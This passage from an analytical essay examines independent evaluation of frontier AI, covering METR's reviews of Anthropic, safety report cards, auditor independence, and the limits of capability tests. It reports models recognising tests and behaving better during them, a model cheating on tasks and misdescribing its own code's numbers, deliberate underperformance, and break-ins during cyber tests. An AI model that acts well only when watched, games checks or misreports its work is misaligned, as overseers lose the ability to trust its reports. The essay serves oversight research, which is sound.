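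### The same grade for different reasons

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses a heading to summarize the review, saying that METR questions the methodology but affirms that risk is low. A headline grade leaves out this kind of disagreement, which can matter a great deal for the next model.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of serious covert harm and to get past the safeguards. In this invented example, the developer puts the chances of these at 2%, 25% and 20%, which multiply to 0.1%. A reviewer who trusts the training and monitoring less puts them at 20%, 1% and 50%, which also multiply to 0.1%, so both call the risk low. For a much stronger model, both raise the chance that it is capable of serious covert harm to 50%. The developer's estimate of the overall risk doubles to 0.2%, while the reviewer's rises to 5%.

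In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's risk rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development as "very low", relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research and development, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

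The conclusion was probably true, but the February survey was weak evidence for it. A reviewer with no tests of its own would have had to reject the grade or accept it unchecked.

In November METR, an invited reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two opinions are compatible, because crossing the threshold does not mean that disaster is near. Classification depends on the threshold, however, so METR thought Anthropic might have misclassified its models.

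METR's doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment do not seem to have changed Anthropic's methods much. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and its main disagreement was over how likely the assessment was to notice a problem that was there. The October review raised much the same doubt about newer models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. In a report to its supporters, METR (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over assessments tied to one model. Company-wide assessments have the advantage that they can cover models a company never releases, which may include its most capable one.

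### Report cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six domains. An independent panel of experts gives the grades on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The three highest-ranked companies did as follows.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
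| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta came fourth. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F overall.

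The six domains seem to count about equally. Converting Anthropic's domain letters back to numbers and averaging them gives 2.55, a little below the published 2.66. The same calculation gives slightly low results for the other two companies, as expected if the institute averages exact scores and rounds each domain down to a letter. The overall scores are also rounded down, so a small change in score can change the letter. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, while Google DeepMind was 0.01 above the cutoff for a C.

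If the weights are equal, a company can earn a good part of its grade by publishing. If Anthropic kept the same models and safeguards but got an F for information sharing, its overall score would drop by 3.3/6, or 0.55, to 2.11. The actual drop would be larger, because the panel would also have less evidence for its other grades. The index therefore cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but does not publish them.

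It is an even weaker guide to how dangerous a particular model is. A company with weak models can score below one with dangerous models if its documentation is worse. Mistral came last, though its models are far from the most capable. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The panel also considers company conduct that has little to do with a model's capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers raised the industry's turn towards military uses as an emerging harm.

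Still, the index does more than count documents. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, however much it published. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The reviewers didn't need inside access to find this, but they did have to compare old and new policies across several companies.

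SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the quality of companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest in its July 2025 ratings, at 35%. A company can easily raise either organisation's score by writing more policies. This is a mild kind of gaming, since outsiders can hold a company to what it publishes, but the score may improve without the models becoming any less dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute has its own bias, because it campaigns for stricter control of AI and bad grades help its case. But it doesn't depend on any developer for access, so it has less to lose than METR from giving a harsh grade.

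### Who pays, and who could stop the work

METR relies on donations and says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Developers have given it free access to models and credits for running them. This support creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, because it doesn't fund salaries. But large tests use a lot of computing, so an evaluator that lost its credits would have to run fewer of these tests or raise more money.

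Other evaluators do paid work for the companies whose models they test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a developer or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell AI services and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, so it may meet these criteria as written, but it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Claude. The European Commission's check on its experts' recent contracts would reveal such a deal.

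In the same October announcement, Anthropic said it was giving METR much closer access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks.

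The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that the company lets it keep. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited firm would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

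People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid because the developers trained many of the people who understand the models. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR published strong criticism in March and May, and Anthropic then gave it more access. METR published its harshest review five days after the October announcement, under older terms that still allowed a veto. None of this proves that Anthropic would tolerate a finding that threatened a launch, because METR has so far agreed that the overall risk is low.

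An outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, in which the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no other case as serious.

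### What evaluators can print

Early reviews involved much negotiation over the text. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. This probably improved the report, but it also meant that METR had helped shape the document it was judging. In its March and May 2026 reviews, METR addressed this by publishing one review of the report as first submitted and another of the revised version, so readers could see what had been wrong before METR pointed it out.

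Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls within those categories. METR has kept the right to state whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

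The October review relied on a single document and was published without redactions. The November assessment drew on far more of Anthropic's data, but redactions hid most of the best evidence from readers. This trade-off may be general, because the information most useful for evaluating a company's progress is also what its rivals would most like to have. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, and if AI research is dangerous, helping rivals speed up would also be a safety problem. But Anthropic also decided what to redact, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it redacted too much.

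Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because most claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Published evidence would let rival companies copy what works, let outside scientists take part, and make it easier to tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

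Cotra concedes that secrecy and limited staff rule out complete openness. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to her ideal but left out its prompts and code. The November redactions are a bigger problem for her argument, because scientists who cannot see the most informative evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, which is what she wanted to avoid.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

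The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

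The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to catch false reports. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading over the limit as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with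 most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the central fund. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams who assess the same model for misalignment may disagree in good faith, which makes a lenient evaluator harder to detect. A developer would also have to give both teams the same access.

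The pressure on AI evaluators is also different. METR takes no fee and depends on developers mainly for access, which a central fund would not change. To get the same effect, someone other than the developer would have to decide which evaluators get access and for how long.

Credit ratings are a familiar warning of what can go wrong when AI developers can shop for an evaluator. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and can switch agencies if they expect a poor rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

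AI evaluators differ from credit rating agencies in two important ways. Bonds default often enough for investors to check an agency's record, but an evaluator that wrongly calls catastrophic risk low may look right for years. Regulators also built credit ratings into the rules for banks and funds, which forced issuers to get them, whereas no AI developer needs a good review from METR to sell its model. Evaluators therefore face less pressure to be lenient, but a developer that expects a bad review can choose not to ask for one.

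### Proposals for a profession of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to private information. They define four levels to show readers how much assurance an audit provides. An audit at the lowest level examines a system for a limited time, while the highest level requires continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They treat the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. These labels would have helped readers of METR's work, since "METR agrees that the risk is low" could refer to the lightweight October review or the far deeper one in November.

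Assurance levels do not determine who picks the auditor. Under Illinois's audit law, developers hire their own auditors, as audited companies did in Gujarat before the trial. Another proposal would have governments license private verification bodies and let developers choose among them. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection if such a body certified their models. Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but the licensed bodies would still compete for customers, and the most lenient might get the most business, so the government would need to check their work and be ready to revoke licences.

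Random assignment deals with that problem directly, but it needs a pool of largely interchangeable evaluators. METR, which works on automated research, and SecureBio, which works on viruses, could not easily do each other's work. With two or three qualified organisations in each field, a developer would also know roughly whom to expect and could court them all in advance.

Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a legal "safe harbour" for people who test models without an invitation. Companies' terms of service often forbid the methods that testers use, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit. The proposal would protect good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure. It would not help an embedded evaluator, who needs protection against losing access after a critical finding. A fixed term that the developer cannot cut short would help.

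Developers have promised to do more. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding would be better than company money, but it also matters who writes the rules, and a company that the evaluators are supposed to check will write the first draft.

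Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, a team of six would cost $3 million. That would be 0.015% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion and a noticeable but bearable 0.6% for one with sales of $500 million. The developer's staff time spent answering questions and preparing data could easily cost more than the evaluators.

The security objection is stronger. Every outsider with deep access gives thieves and foreign spies another way in, and a small nonprofit is easier to attack than a company with a large security department. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill in credits, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information,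 but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Having evaluators work on the developer's own equipment reduces this danger but makes them more dependent on the developer.

Outside testers can also cause accidents. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in misconfigured cyber tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the real internet.

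A shortage of expertise may be the main constraint on independent evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that evaluators need skills suited to the particular system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators also have to test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Few people can do this work, and developers can usually pay them more. A strict ban on developers' former employees would shrink the pool further. Barring evaluators from working for the developer for a year or two after a review would shrink it less, because everyone with the skills would still be eligible, though the restriction might deter some of them.

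## How far test results can support a classification

Any grade based on capability depends on inferring what a model could do in the world from its test results. Success supports this inference much better than failure does. A model that completes a simulated attack can clearly carry out that kind of attack, but one that fails may have had the wrong tools or too little time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability test as a lower bound, because someone with better software, more computing power or a better understanding of the model may get it to do more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

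### Why a failed test proves little

The most common problem is weak elicitation, as when DeepSeek-R1 scored badly because it kept running out of tokens. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A new model can therefore look weaker than a well-tested older one because it was tested badly.

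Testers who are short of time can make fewer attempts at each task, so they are more likely to miss something a model can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Each task would take a person more than eight hours. On the other ten tasks it solved, a tester with time for one attempt could easily have recorded a failure. If a model succeeds one time in five, a single attempt misses the ability 80% of the time, and ten attempts miss it about 11% of the time.

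The tested version may also be weaker than a later one, as Mythos Preview's early failure on the Cooling Tower range showed. Even if the developer never changes the model, other people can improve its performance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test when it came out in November 2025. Within weeks, the start-up Poetiq reached 54% with the same model by adding software that made it check and revise its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from about 80 cents to about $31, which would not deter a serious attacker. A grade based on the first result would soon have been out of date.

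Tests can also overstate what a model can do, because test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' figures come from their everyday research, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how a model would perform for an attacker, who can choose a task that suits it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

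### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 200 are above a danger threshold. A test catches 70% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800. It therefore passes 60 models above the threshold and 720 below it, so a model that passes still has about an 8% chance (60 of 780) of being above the threshold.

In general, if b is the share of models above the threshold, c the share of those that the test catches and f the share of harmless models that it flags, the chance is:

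P(above, given a pass) = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The table shows what happens when the test gets worse or the models get better.

| | Share truly above the threshold | Catch rate | Models flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a passing model is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20% | 70% | 220 | 8% |
| Weaker elicitation | 20% | 40% | 160 | 14% |
| More capable models | 60% | 70% | 460 | 33% |

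With weak elicitation, a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to 14%, so the test is not much better than none. The number of flagged models also falls from 220 to 160. An official who saw only that number might conclude that models had become safer.

The last row is a bigger problem for regulators because the testers have made no mistake. The test is as accurate as before, but a larger share of models is now dangerous, so a pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe. For this reason alone, a test that gave useful reassurance in 2024 could give much less in 2026.

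None of these rates is known for a real test of dangerous capabilities. Measuring a catch rate would require models whose true abilities were already established by other means.

### Models that recognise a test

Misalignment grades are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. These grades depend on what a model tends to do, and a model can behave well just for the length of a test, though it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

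*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

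This measurement also depends on elicitation. Asking every model the same questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may not do it unprompted, or may recognise the test without behaving differently.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. However, a model can recognise a test without saying so.

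A small experiment on Anthropic's latest public model, Fable 5.2, suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one added sentence, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

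The same post shows how this could mislead a grader. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, so Fable 5.2 looked much more honest. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. In some of the traps, it misdescribed the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first suspected that the grading software was raising false alarms.

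### How developers and evaluators adjust

Anthropic checks a model's internal activity, as well as what it writes, for awareness that it is being tested. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

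cheema complains that the company barely estimates how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The size depends heavily on which tests the model recognises. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness suppressed it completely in 43% of them. If the other 57% are typical, the true rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8%, which is a modest correction. But if the model recognises mainly the most serious scenarios, the audit could miss nearly all of its worst behaviour.

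It is also unclear whether a model will behave better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it expects no consequences, and the UK institute's researchers suspected something similar when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July.

Evaluators can estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness and rerunning the test. Hua recounts that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned responses sometimes became more common. This suggests the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression made that model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many outside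 evaluators lack. Altering those internals could also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness.

Developers can instead make tests harder to distinguish from real use. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). This may have helped, but awareness of being tested still shaped a choice in more than a third of that model's audit transcripts. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

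Models can also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it had to rely partly on what OpenAI told it.

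An evaluator can also decline to give a grade. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The refusal was honest, but a voluntary system has no rule for what should follow, so a developer can release an ungraded model just as it can release one with a good grade.

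### Tuning a model to a known test

Developers can also tune a model to the test. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and it came second. The public version ranked around 32nd when the site added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own policy.

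Later that month, Sara Hooker and other researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Picking the best of many results inflates a score even without any tuning. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically score about two standard errors above the true level.

A developer that wants a low danger grade could reverse the techniques Meta used to seek a high score. It could tune a version of its model to do badly on known questions, or submit only the lowest of several results.

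Private test sets make it harder to tune a model to the test, for the same reason the NSA's classified benchmark does, and they can also reveal tuning. An evaluator writes new questions as hard as the public ones and compares the scores. A large gap suggests that the model learned the public test instead of the skill. A private set becomes less protective with use, because each test run through a developer's servers may show the company some of the questions. It also would not have helped with Llama 4, where Meta submitted a different version from the one it released. To prevent that, the evaluator must test the released version too.

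### When models outgrow the tests

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

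METR needed harder tasks because models could complete nearly all of the old ones. To estimate a model's horizon, a tester needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January, the upper limit of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure (METR, 2026). For Opus 4.6, released in February, Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was 5.5 times the central figure.

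If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 40 hours, the central estimate would have put Opus 4.6 well below it, but the range around that estimate would have extended far above it. A saturated test, one that recent models nearly max out, can still show that a weak model is below a danger threshold, but it cannot show this for a strong model when the threshold is higher than the test's hardest tasks. The classification then depends on other evidence, usually expert opinion.

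Anthropic faced this problem with Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical blog post about the model's system card, reports that the model scored about 100% on Cybench, a hacking test, and that Anthropic was discontinuing its saturated tests of AI research ability. The saturated tests probably help explain why the company relied partly on the staff survey that METR later criticised.

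Measurements are also less exact for longer tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for judging how fast models are improving than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold.

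Keeping the tests up to date will be expensive. If the trend continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If two experts completed each of 50 tasks that long, the work would take 27,000 hours, or about 13 years full-time. Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful, because teams can split most projects of that size into shorter pieces. Agents that can do week-long tasks may be able to work through much larger projects in the same way.

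Many important abilities don't have checkable answers. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed clearly useful, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. For now, these results offer some reassurance about automated research. But people have to grade such work, so testers can run fewer of these tasks and will disagree more about the results.

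### Allowing for the errors

Repeated testing is the simplest remedy. Suppose each of the 1,000 models in the example takes two tests and passes only if neither flags it. If the tests make independent mistakes, together they miss 9% of the dangerous models, and a passing model's chance of being above the threshold falls from 8% to 2.7%. But they also wrongly flag 19% of the harmless models, up from 10%. If both tests use the same weak software and make mistakes on the same models, the second adds no information. Tests by different teams using different methods are therefore more useful than extra runs of one test.

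A model with a 2.7% chance of being dangerous should still get a high grade if missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, because the cut-off for a high grade is then 1%. Getting the chance below 1% would take three independent tests, which together would wrongly flag 27% of the harmless models. Three truly independent tests are also hard to get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity, so it measures some models late and skips others.

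Regular retesting at least catches gradual improvement. After studying the biology results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that have kept these models below CB-2, and he doubts that retesting would give advance warning if the jump were sudden.

A safety margin sets the alarm below the dangerous level, to cover both measurement error and growth before the next test. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and an evaluator tests every six months, a model line could improve by a factor of 3.2 between tests. Since measurements could also be off by a factor of 2.3, the alarm should be at about a seventh of the dangerous level. If that level were 160 hours, about a working month, the alarm would be at 22 hours, which the best public models have already passed. Adequate margins would therefore put many harmless models in the higher class.

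Developers already use margins in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's hacking filters a wider margin because the model's cyber skills had improved, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. It made a similar choice for Opus 5.5 but called the margin temporary while it works on reducing false alarms. Customers have harmless requests blocked every day because of the margin, so a developer is always under pressure to narrow it.

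Evidence from real use, such as METR's November study of Anthropic's research, avoids some of the artificiality of tests. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. In September, Anthropic had reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Both findings may be right, since METR's figure includes other causes. METR's range also includes values below and above two, so it cannot settle whether the company had reached a doubling. METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

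Real use is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters, because the first clear evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon could be an attack. Real use works better for abilities that show up in the company's own daily use of the model, where staff can notice them before the public gets it.

When the evidence is unclear, the classification depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous, weak tests favour the developer, which then has a reason to keep them weak. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones count against it. The EU's compute presumption places the burden on the developer. The developer is also usually best placed to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the most computing power.

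However, if no current test can rule out a harmful capability, no developer can prove its model safe beyond doubt, so a workable rule would require evidence that developers can provide. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish each capability result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. An official could then refuse a low grade if a skilled attacker would have more time, better tools or fewer restrictions than the testers had. For open-weight models, the paper recommends elicitation testing before release, because no one can withdraw the model if a later test finds greater capability.
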